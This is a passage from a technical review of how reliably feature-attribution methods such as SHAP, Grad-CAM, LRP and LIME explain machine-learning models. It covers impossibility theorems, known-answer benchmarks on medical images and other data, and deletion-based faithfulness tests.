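The second aim suits a biologist looking for genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional values spread credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. A different linear model, which spread its coefficients across correlated genes, did about as well with marginal values. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional values took six hours of preparation.

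Other researchers think one version is better in general. Janzing and colleagues prefer marginal values, because measuring an input's effect on a model means changing that input while leaving the others alone. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, calls the conditional version "fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective". *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional values, objects that marginal values require running the model on implausible combinations of inputs. For example, the calculation might combine a patient's real height with someone else's weight, and the model's output for that combination has little practical meaning.

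The marginal version is better for showing that a model relied on an input, because it gives zero to inputs the model ignores. The invented hospital team also needs its chart to show that an input is related to the disease, which neither version can do, as the suppressor example shows.

### Whether a small change would raise or lower the output

People often want to learn something more specific from an attribution, such as whether the predicted risk would rise if a patient's blood pressure rose slightly. The attribution's sign can be misleading here. Suppose a model's only input is spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, and the model is $f(x) = x^2 - x$. At $x = 1$ the output is 0, while the average output is 0.75, so the attribution is −0.75. But the slope at that point is +1, so a small increase in the input raises the output.

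Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is very general. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, which is the set of cases used for comparison. A method is linear if, when a model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the case in question.

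The theorem imagines a user who sees only the attributions and must decide between two descriptions of the model near a given case, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first description, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly accepting the second. Both are measured on the model that is hardest for the user's rule. Whatever rule the user follows,

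$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

A coin toss already achieves a total of 1, so the attributions give no guaranteed advantage over guessing.

The proof relies on changing the model far from the case being explained. If the model's output stays the same for patients whose blood pressure is close to this patient's but changes for everyone else, the average output changes, and so does the attribution. By choosing the change carefully, Bilodeau and colleagues can give the same attribution to a model whose output rises with blood pressure near this patient's value and to one whose output falls there.

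The theorem assumes that the input varies continuously around the case and that some of the baseline lies outside the small range of interest. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and quite differently outside it, which includes neural networks of reasonable size but not linear models. The theorem does not cover conditional SHAP, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to have similar limits. Nor does it strictly apply to the hospital team's decision trees, because their output changes in steps, but a tree can easily produce the same kind of mismatch.

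Because a worst case may be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They considered models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For the baselines they studied, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time. In the example above, with $n = 2$, the figure is about 31 percent.

They then trained neural networks on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the model's response. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

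SHAP values can still be correct as a division of the output, but these results show that the division does not answer this question. A team can answer it directly by changing the input and running the model again. For ten pixels and a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of meaningful effects with no false alarms.

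### No local approximation works everywhere

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that LIME and seven other methods, including integrated gradients and the version of SHAP that works with any model, are mathematically equivalent to fitting a simple model near the case being explained. The methods differ in which altered cases they use and how they measure the error. Grad-CAM falls outside this framework.

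Han and colleagues then proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model could achieve over all possible inputs. However accurate an explanation is near the chosen case, its error reaches at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood. The theorem assumes very little about the model, the measure of error or the type of simple model.

For example, take the model $f(x) = x^2$ for inputs from 0 to 4. Every straight line differs from this curve by at least 2 somewhere in this range. The line $2x - 1$ approximates the model very well near $x = 1$, but at $x = 4$ it gives 7, while the model gives 16.

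This result is less damaging than its name suggests, because nobody should expect a line fitted near one patient to describe all patients. It does not apply if the model is simple enough for the explanation to reproduce it exactly. It is useful because it shows that "the best explanation" has no meaning until someone specifies the neighbourhood. It also helps explain why the methods Krishna and colleagues compared produced conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

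Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is more troubling because it concerns the neighbourhood the user cares about. Both results depend on how complex the model is allowed to be. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) takes a different approach and similarly concludes that common explanations provide no new information about a model that could be arbitrarily complex, but become informative if the model is known to be simple or robust.

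### When the deciding input gets zero

The examples so far involve correlated inputs or questions about small changes. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva found a different problem, which can occur even when the inputs are independent and the Shapley values are exact. They call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction. They showed that a relevant input can have a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant input can have a non-zero one, even in the same explanation.

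*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a model with two inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second input is. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1.

When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, so it is relevant and the second is not. Learning the first input raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, a gain of 0.25. If the second input is already known, learning the first lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and the loss cancel, so the first input gets an attribution of 0 and the second gets 0.25.

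Defenders of SHAP can reply that both numbers are correct. SHAP assigns each input a share of the difference between this output and the average, whereas "relevant" refers to the inputs that guarantee the output. The zero is an accurate average of two opposite effects. This reply is fair for someone who knows how the calculation works, but most readers would take a missing bar to mean that the input made no difference, when here it determined the output by itself.

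In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva proved that these faults can occur in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs. Létoffé and colleagues give further examples with continuous inputs and smoothly varying outputs, so the problem is not limited to toy models with only a few possible outputs.

Létoffé and colleagues also quote a defence of SHAP that acknowledges that studies have found limitations but points to discoveries published in leading journals and to more than 34,000 citations of the original paper by May 2025. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of papers that relied on SHAP. SHAP's record deserves some weight where a later experiment confirmed what a chart had suggested. It gives little support to a chart that nobody followed up, and a list of successes does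 not show how many charts led to no discovery.

### Corrected versions and what "correct" should mean

Létoffé and colleagues apply the Shapley formula to a different game, in which a set of inputs is worth 1 if its values guarantee the prediction and 0 if they do not. In the example above, the first input now gets a Shapley value of 1 and the second gets 0. An input gets 0 in this game exactly when it is irrelevant.

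*Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains that no measure with this guarantee can be fast to compute in general, because deciding whether an input is relevant is computationally hard even for very simple types of classifier. nuSHAP, the software that Létoffé and colleagues describe, therefore estimates the scores. For complex models, it checks only whether the inputs guarantee the prediction within a sample of cases.

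They compared the five top-ranked inputs from nuSHAP and ordinary SHAP on 11 datasets, using a score on which 1 means identical rankings. Their summary, "essentially no correlation", is too strong, because the average score was 0.84 on one dataset and about 0.7 on another, though it was close to zero on a dataset of handwritten digits. A low score shows that the two definitions of importance differ in practice, but it does not show which one a doctor needs.

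Other researchers have tried to correct for suppressors. The Pattern method measures how strongly each input varies with the model's output, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to more complex models. The table applies four definitions of importance to the sensor example, with $s = 1$, $d = 2$, and both drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1.

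| Method | First input ($s + d$) | Second input ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Létoffé and colleagues' corrected scores | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

The corrected scores divide the credit equally, because both inputs are needed to guarantee the output. Only Pattern gives the suppressor zero, which hides the fact that the model subtracts it. All four rows are correct by construction, so readers cannot use that phrase to choose among them.

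Haufe and colleagues say the difficulty arises because researchers usually design an algorithm first and then look for uses, without defining a correct answer. The usual tests of faithfulness don't define one either. Deleting the second sensor would make the model less accurate, so a method that gives that sensor a high score would pass these tests.

They propose that researchers first ask users what they need to know, then state that need as a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers. No existing method serves both a developer who wants a list of every input the model uses, so as to remove the others, and a regulator who wants to know whether a hiring model exploits an applicant's sex or only corrects for its influence on another input.

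Haufe and colleagues also propose a formal requirement that a method give importance only to inputs that are statistically associated with the target. This rules out suppressors, but it can also rule out inputs that matter. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two genes is active, and each gene is active in half of all people, independently of the other. Neither gene alone is associated with the disease, although together they determine it. A method that met the requirement would give both genes zero importance. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that importance needs a clearer definition for inputs that interact in this way.

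### What makes attributions misleading, and how often

The examples suggest that an exact attribution can mislead when inputs are correlated or interact. Correlation makes the two versions of SHAP differ and makes suppressors possible. When inputs interact, the effect of one depends on another, and a decisive input's contributions can cancel.

The choice of baseline can change an attribution even when the model is simple. If a model returns a measurement unchanged and a patient's value is 4, the attribution is +4 when the comparison group averages 0 and −2 when it averages 6. A hospital that compares its patients with one another could therefore get the opposite sign from one that compares them with the general public. Janzing and colleagues discuss a model that adds two independent inputs, each of which can be 1 or 2. When both are 2, the input that is less often 2 gets the larger attribution,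 although the model treats the inputs identically. They consider this reasonable because the rarer value does more to explain why the output is unusual. But a reader could mistake the larger attribution for a sign that the model gives that input more weight.

An additive model with independent inputs avoids the first two problems. Its marginal and conditional values agree, and if it is also linear, the sign of each coefficient shows whether increasing that input raises or lowers the output. Few medical datasets have independent inputs, and people usually choose a black-box model because they expect interactions. The hospital team's model therefore probably has dependent inputs and interactions, so its attributions could be misleading.

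That does not show that its charts are misleading. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that bad cases exist for any number of yes-or-no inputs, but they leave the question of how common such models are to future research. With 20 such inputs, there are more than a million possible patients and $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible yes-or-no models, and the theorem would hold even if only a tiny fraction of those models had the fault. Training also favours some models over others, so that fraction would not be the rate among published models.

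Bilodeau and colleagues come closer to measuring frequency because they tested trained networks on real data, but their result applies only to two questions about small changes, on eight datasets. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. It recommends that researchers in each field run simulations with realistic data for which they know the right answer.

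## Experiments where the right answer is known

Proofs that attributions can mislead do not show how often they do so in practice, and many researchers who leave a tool untested can reply that someone else has already tested it. *Multi-Attention Stacked Ensemble for Lung Cancer Detection in CT Scans* (2025), for example, explains its model with GradCAM++, a later version of Grad-CAM, and cites another paper for the claim that GradCAM++ explains complex medical images more reliably. *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025) uses Grad-CAM to "validate" that its cancer model relied on clinically relevant features rather than spurious ones. The researchers also considered drawing heatmaps for other diseases, but the first results were visually ambiguous.

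This defence holds only if a tool that works on one kind of data also works on another, which experiments with known answers can test.

### How to build a known answer

The hypothetical hospital team could run such an experiment on its own records. It would add a column of random codes, with higher codes on average for patients who developed heart disease, and train a new model. It would then shuffle the codes among the patients and measure how much accuracy the model lost. A large loss would confirm that the model relied on the codes, so a faithful chart would have to show a long bar for them.

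A model can ignore a planted clue. Without shuffling the codes, the team couldn't tell whether a missing bar meant that the chart was wrong or that the model had never used the code.

Researchers also have to decide whether the right answer should be true to the model or true to the data. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, choose the model. To find the true importance $g_j$ of one part $S_j$ of an input $x$, they alter or remove that part and record how much the model's output falls:

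$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

This works even for an inaccurate model, because it measures what the model does. But it also uses only one definition of importance, so an explanation method based on a different definition will score lower.

### Brain scans and photographs give opposite rankings

*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) most directly tested the defence that explanation methods have already been validated elsewhere, by running the same methods on brain scans and ordinary photographs.

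Siegel and colleagues had scans from about 45,000 people, along with measurements such as the volume of the hippocampus. A raw measurement would make a poor test because brain regions vary together with age and head size. A network could estimate the size of the hippocampus from the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, which are easier to see. The researchers therefore subtracted the patterns that each measurement shared with others. The network had to predict what was left, which depended almost entirely on the target region. When the researchers erased that region from the scans, the network could predict almost nothing.

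An explanation counted as a hit if the target was among the three regions it marked most strongly. The ranking covered about 100 regions, so random marks would hit the target roughly 3 percent of the time. The table compares Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from several noisy copies of a scan.

| What the network predicted | Grad-CAM hits | SmoothGrad hits |
|---|---|---|
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% |
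| Pallidum, brightness | 71% | 99% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0% | 99% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, had a different fault. Four versions of LRP strongly marked areas far from the target in 36 to 56 percent of cases on average, compared with 4 percent for SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM and LRP were the two most common methods in the reviews of brain-imaging papers that Siegel and colleagues consulted.

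The ranking reversed on 7,769 photographs. LRP and Grad-CAM marked the object named in the label well, while SmoothGrad did comparatively poorly. Grad-CAM's success on photographs would therefore have been a poor reason to choose it for a brain study.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. The right answer for the photographs was an outline of the object, but a network may also use the background. The photograph network sorted pictures into classes, while most of the brain networks estimated a quantity. Siegel and colleagues suspect that some LRP rules suit classification better because they discount evidence against an output, so the type of task may explain part of the reversal.

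Some of the marks LRP places outside the target may be faithful. To predict what is left of a measurement after the subtraction, a network has to compare the target with the rest of the brain, so other regions can act as suppressor variables. Erasing the target shows that the network needs it, but not that it uses nothing else. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and argue that medical users need explanations to mark the regions directly related to the prediction. Suppressor variables can't account for Grad-CAM missing the target, because the network needs the target.

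Mainali and Weber want a new test in every application, and Grad-CAM's results support this. The caudate and the putamen are adjacent structures deep in the brain, yet Grad-CAM found one in 84 percent of scans and never found the other. SmoothGrad, however, succeeded on all eight measurements, and the overall pattern held when the researchers repeated the work with a second type of convolutional network. One thorough test may therefore be enough for later papers that use the same method on similar scans, with a similar model and task.

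The choice of explanation method can also change a medical conclusion. Siegel and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from brain scans and compared explanations of its estimates for 142 patients with multiple sclerosis and for matched healthy people. According to LRP and Grad-CAM, the patients' enlarged ventricles raised the network's age estimates, but according to SmoothGrad, the network gave the ventricles less weight in these patients.

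### A watermark planted in photographs

Heatmaps can also mislead on photographs. *Feature salience* made three training sets from 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. In the first, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped predict the answer. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks.

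The researchers confirmed that networks trained on the first set had used the watermark as a clue. These networks scored 0.92 on new pictures with the same pattern (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but only 0.79 when the watermark was no longer more common in pictures of dogs. Networks trained on the second set scored 0.89 in both cases.

The watermark stood out hardly more for the first group of networks than for the second, though it should have stood out much more if attributions reflected what a network had learned. The researchers tried five methods, including integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two versions of LRP. In all three groups, pixels under a watermark received about twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in this importance. Whether the watermark had been a clue during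 training explained only 2 or 3 percent of the variation between the first two groups. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't involve the network, produced similar maps.

The researchers then reversed the numbers that encode brightness, so that 0 stood for white instead of black. The pictures looked the same and the networks did about as well as before. But gradient-based SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

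The watermark may deserve some importance in a heatmap even when it was not a clue. A network may learn to subtract it, and a watermark may confuse a network that has never seen one. The third group's score fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had a watermark. But the heatmap looks nearly the same whether or not a network uses the watermark as a shortcut.

This weakens a well-known success story, in which earlier researchers used LRP to discover that a classifier was recognising horses by a photographer's watermark. The classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but LRP would probably have highlighted it even if the classifier had ignored it. The experiment used only one type of convolutional network and did not test Grad-CAM or LIME, so it doesn't show how those two would perform.

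### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

Medical researchers often use an expert's outline of the disease in place of a planted feature. Saporta and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods on chest X-rays this way in 2022. According to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, two senior radiologists outlined the findings, and three others marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the human benchmark, by 24 percent on average.

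Researchers still use chest X-rays on which an expert has outlined the abnormality. *MedicalPatchNet* reports a hit rate, the share of cases in which the heatmap's strongest point falls inside the expert's outline. The hit rate is easy to understand but depends on the size of the outline. A random point will often hit an enlarged heart, which fills much of the picture, but will hit a small nodule much less often.

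Results on three-dimensional scans can be much worse. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional network without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 maps marked the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core.

*Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) examined Grad-CAM with five network designs on lung cancer CT scans from 110 patients. The networks classified between 83 and 89 percent of the test images correctly. On ten example images, two of the convolutional networks produced diffuse heatmaps, and a third often marked the edge of the image. A vision transformer, a newer design that relates all parts of an image to one another, located tumours most precisely but marked the background in one healthy scan.

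This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because Panboonyuen defines three numerical measures of heatmap quality but reports no scores for them. Panboonyuen also states in the abstract that Grad-CAM works worse on the transformer, but describes the transformer's maps as the most precise when discussing the images. The study shows that heatmaps for the same scan can differ a lot between networks, but it can't show which design Grad-CAM explains best.

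### Planted words and language models

Researchers can plant words as easily as watermarks. For example, they could insert a made-up word into film reviews and label every review that contains it as positive. A classifier trained on these reviews should learn to rely on the word, and a faithful explanation should rank it first. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) set out a protocol for testing whether four popular methods reveal such shortcuts. Settings that others had dismissed as inferior sometimes did better than the recommended ones. A paper that cites an earlier test therefore needs to use the same settings as well as the same method.

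Large language models are harder to test because they write long answers and can draw on what they memorised during training. If a researcher deletes a sentence from the prompt, the model may produce the same statement from memory, a problem that *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also notes. The output would then hardly change, even if the model had used the sentence in its original answer.

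*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies the known-answer design to models' explanations of their own answers. The researchers add text that points to a particular answer, measure whether it influenced the model, and compare the result with the model's explanation. An explanation can omit something that influenced the model or cite something that did not. The two error rates count equally, so a model whose explanations always cited the added text would score 50 percent.

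Researchers usually test feature attributions for language models by deleting the top-ranked words, which is a weaker test. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), a method that combines attributions into a graph beat the standard approach in all 40 tests on two datasets, by 11 percent on average. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares several methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on six models but only seven prompts. Neither comparison has a planted answer, so a better result shows that a method finds more influential words but doesn't show that its scores are right.

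Results also vary between language models. A model's attention weights govern how much it draws on each earlier word. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) found that simply averaging these weights worked almost as well as fitting a surrogate for some models but not for others.

SHAP did only moderately well in a test on features inside a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features. The correlation between a feature's score and the size of its effect was 0.26 in one set-up and 0.28 in another. SHAP did not significantly predict the direction of the effect. The coefficients of a linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

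### The same birds as pictures and as time series

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted one image problem to time series, which makes it easier to see what difference the type of data makes. They began with computer-drawn birds made of six parts, including a beak, wings and a tail. The combination of parts determines a bird's class. They reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, trained a network to tell 47 classes apart, and removed one part at a time to find its true importance.

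Their main score compares shares of importance. If $e_j$ is the share that an explanation gives to part $j$ and $g_j$ is the true share, then

$$\text{SIM} = \sum_j \min(e_j, g_j)$$

Suppose the wings really account for 60 percent of the importance, the beak for 30 and the tail for 10, but an explanation gives them 20, 30 and 50 percent. The score is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6, where 1 is perfect.

No method averaged more than 0.38 on the silhouettes. Three gradient-based methods scored slightly higher than the rest, and LIME scored lowest at 0.29. On a second measure, which tests whether a method ranks important areas above randomly chosen ones, LIME scored highest at 0.93, while the gradient-based methods scored between 0.50 and 0.56, close to the chance level of 0.5. LIME had an advantage on this measure because separate software had already divided each picture into patches and isolated the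 bird from the background. LIME could therefore avoid the empty background without identifying which part of the bird mattered.

The researchers turned each bird's outline into a time series by measuring the distance from the centre to successive points along the outline, which gave a sequence of up to 1,251 values. RISE, which hides random stretches of the sequence and records the model's output, scored highest at 0.52. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, scored 0.007.

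KernelSHAP treated every point as a separate input. Neighbouring points on an outline carry almost the same information, so hiding one changes the model's output very little. When a related method applied the SHAP formula to windows of neighbouring points instead, the score rose to 0.42. Neighbouring measurements in a heart trace are also similar, because a single heartbeat covers many of them. A SHAP chart of a heart trace may therefore depend as much on how the researchers grouped the measurements as on the model.

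Researchers have known for some time that methods designed for pictures need separate tests on time series. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) was the first systematic comparison across several network designs for series with more than one variable. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) examines both the average result and how results vary between individual series, though it uses no planted answer. This variation matters to doctors, who see one patient's explanation at a time and gain little from a good average.

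### Tables and the choice of right answer

Benchmark designers disagree about what the right answer is for tables of records like the hospital team's. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used a table with three inputs, each with about 100 possible levels, and defined an input's importance as the change in output when that input drops by one level. Plain gradients scored 0.98, KernelSHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

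Gradients were almost certain to win, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and the right answer was defined the same way. The labels come from a formula that adds three terms, the first two of which are $0.5\sin(\pi x_1/2)$ and $0.25\sin(\pi x_2/2)$. When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the first term is at its peak, so a small step in $x_1$ barely changes it, and by this rule $x_2$ is about 45 times as important. KernelSHAP instead compared the inputs with a reference of zero. Relative to that reference, the first term adds 0.5 and the second only 0.18, so ranking $x_1$ first is also a correct description of the formula.

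*AGOP-IxG* (2026) includes a table of 20 inputs, 15 of them noise. In its linear test, the right answer is based on each coefficient multiplied by the input's difference from its average. Marginal SHAP values for a linear model follow the same formula, so this benchmark should favour SHAP, just as the other benchmark favours gradients.

Correlated inputs make it harder to decide which explanation is right. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) arranged 50 inputs in ten groups of five and raised the correlation within each group from 0 to 0.95. It counted explanations as right if they divided credit equally within a group. The paper acknowledges that a model may use one input and ignore its near-copies, in which case an explanation that credits only that input would be legitimate. The paper's method deliberately spreads the model's reliance across each group, which partly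 accounts for its good results on equal division.

The same problem arises with scientific data. In Chen and colleagues' gene experiment, a model could predict the drug response well from only some of the 40 genes that affected it. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) recommends that climate researchers use both evaluation metrics and benchmark datasets to choose a method suited to their problem.

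### Which methods lead on which data

| Data | What counted as right | Best result | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans (Siegel and colleagues) | The region behind a measurement | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM missed regions, and LRP marked unrelated ones |
| Photographs (Siegel and colleagues) | The outline of the labelled object | LRP and Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad comparatively poor |
| Photographs with a watermark (*Feature salience*) | Whether the watermark had been a clue | None of five methods | All five barely responded |
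| Chest X-rays (AuntMinnie, results from 2022) | Radiologists' outlines | Grad-CAM | All seven methods worse than radiologists |
| Bird silhouettes (Miró-Nicolau and colleagues) | The effect of removing a part | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, 0.38 | LIME, 0.29 |
| Bird outlines as time series (Miró-Nicolau and colleagues) | The effect of removing a part | RISE, 0.52 | KernelSHAP, 0.007 |
| Table with three inputs (Miró-Nicolau and colleagues) | The effect of one small step | Gradients, 0.98 | LIME, 0.56 |
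| Features inside a language model (*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*) | The direction of a feature's effect | Coefficients of a linear classifier, 0.41 | SHAP, no significant match |

The scores measure different things, so they can only be compared within a row.

### Why the rankings change

Correlated neighbours and the definition of importance account for some of these differences. Another cause is the baseline, the value that stands in for a "missing" input. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of small models with known attributions, calculates even the right answers relative to a chosen baseline. In a silhouette, zero means empty background, which is what would be there if the wing were gone. In a brain scan, zero means no brain tissue at that point. In the hospital team's table, zero can mean a blood pressure that no living patient could have.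 A zero baseline therefore makes a sensible comparison for the silhouette and a strange one for the scan and the table. The same problem may explain why reversing the brightness code changed the importance of the watermark, since the reversal turned zero from black into white.

Grad-CAM also has low resolution because it draws on a coarse grid. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) includes a benchmark designed to expose this, with geometric shapes, some very small, hidden in crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. But a finer grid does not always help. When Siegel and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to an earlier layer with higher resolution, its average hit rate on brain scans fell from 38 to 23 percent, though it rose sharply for the hippocampus. They suggest that Grad-CAM suits objects that a network assembles from simpler shapes, such as a dog made of ears, legs and fur, whereas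 a brain lesion may be only a patch of unusually bright points.

Whether an explanation method works can also depend on the model's design. Networks that analyse microscope slides often divide a slide into many small pieces and pool the results. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), pooling can weaken or distort the gradients that Grad-CAM needs and so produce misleading heatmaps. Testing Grad-CAM on an ordinary image classifier would not reveal this problem.

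### A bad explanation or a bad model?

A model can also reach its answer in an unexpected way. For one network, Grad-CAM often marked the edge of the lung scan, and Panboonyuen took this as a sign that the network relied on something other than the tumour. But as with the dental X-rays, the heatmap alone cannot show whether the network used the edge or Grad-CAM marked the wrong place. The same doubt applies to the 150 maps that the radiologist judged.

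*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* examines heatmaps from models that diagnose glaucoma from retinal images. For glaucoma cases in the researchers' own dataset, the heatmaps mostly highlighted the parts of the optic disc that doctors consider important. On images from other sources, the heatmaps no longer matched those parts, and the models were less accurate. The models may have used different evidence in the new images, or the heatmaps may have become less faithful.

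A team should retrain a bad model, but if only the heatmap is unfaithful, it should keep the model and discard the heatmap. Siegel and colleagues could mostly tell these cases apart because they had removed the indirect routes to a correct prediction before training, so a network that predicted well had to use the target region.

Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* that a plausible heatmap can accompany a wrong prediction. They also report that hospital teams increasingly inspect such heatmaps when checking a system before use.

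### What a planted answer leaves out

Planted features are often easier to find than real ones. *Feature salience* warns that a visually prominent artificial lesion may make a heatmap method look better than it is, because methods that respond to bright or sharp structures will mark the lesion regardless of what the network has learned. A fairer test would plant a feature that blends into its surroundings.

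Synthetic tables may also be less complex than real ones. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a tool that estimates SHAP values without access to the model. Its estimates were consistently good on 950 synthetic datasets but more variable on real data, and its developers concluded that their synthetic data did not yet capture some features of real tables. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues want synthetic benchmarks to complement evaluation in real applications, not replace it.

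A method that passes a known-answer test can still mislead a doctor about the disease. If a network relies on differences between scanners, a faithful explanation would highlight those differences, and a doctor might mistake them for biology. Siegel and colleagues cite research suggesting that up to half of explanations in realistic settings may reflect such spurious associations.

Planting a feature also changes the model. If the hospital team added its column of codes and SHAP ranked that column first, the result would apply to a new model with one dominant feature. The model in the team's paper combines many weaker features, and SHAP could still rank those in the wrong order.

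## Tests an application paper can run and how far they can be trusted

The hospital team can also test the charts of the model it published, without planting anything in the data. Most of these tests need only the data, the model and some computing time, so they would suit the many practitioners who don't know how to check an explanation. However, researchers have found faults in nearly all of the tests.

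### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

If a chart correctly ranks the inputs a model used for one patient, removing the top-ranked inputs should change the output more than removing others. To test this, the team sets the three inputs with the longest bars to neutral values, such as their averages across all patients, and runs the model again. The team then does the same for many random sets of three inputs.

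Suppose a model outputs a risk of 0.90. Removing the three top-ranked inputs lowers it to 0.55, but removing three random inputs lowers it to 0.60 on average. The ranking therefore accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.35 fall, which is weak evidence that the ranking is right. If random removal had lowered the output only to 0.85, the same fall to 0.55 would have been good evidence.

The average doesn't show how much the random sets vary. Twenty inputs give 1,140 possible sets of three, so the team could try them all and report how many lower the output further than the chart's top three. It should also repeat the test on every patient held back from training, because one patient is weak evidence. Inputs that the chart shows as lowering the risk need a separate test, since deleting a protective factor should raise the output.

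This test needs about 100,000 predictions for 1,000 patients with 100 random sets each, which an ordinary computer can usually make within minutes for an ensemble of trees. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) ran five measures on a machine with a 14-core processor and 16 gigabytes of memory.

Researchers also run the test in reverse, keeping only the top-ranked inputs and removing the rest. The two versions can favour different explanations. Suppose a model outputs 0.10 with no inputs, adds 0.60 if at least one of two duplicate inputs is present, and adds 0.20 if a third input is present. With all three inputs, the output is 0.90.

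| Input named by the explanation | Output if only that input stays | Output if only that input goes |
|---|---|---|
| One of the duplicates | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| The third input | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Keeping one input favours the first explanation, because the duplicate alone preserves most of the output, whereas deleting one input favours the second, because the remaining duplicate compensates for the loss. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that such reversals can occur between any two of these measures and a third standard one, which checks whether the attributions predict the size of each change in output. They argue that the measures test different statements about the model, so authors have to decide what their explanation is supposed to mean before they choose one.

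### Retraining after deletion

Deletion can also produce cases unlike anything in the training data. If the team replaces a patient's upper blood pressure reading with the average but keeps an unusually high lower reading, the lower reading may exceed the upper one. The output may then change because the combination is impossible rather than because the model has lost useful information.

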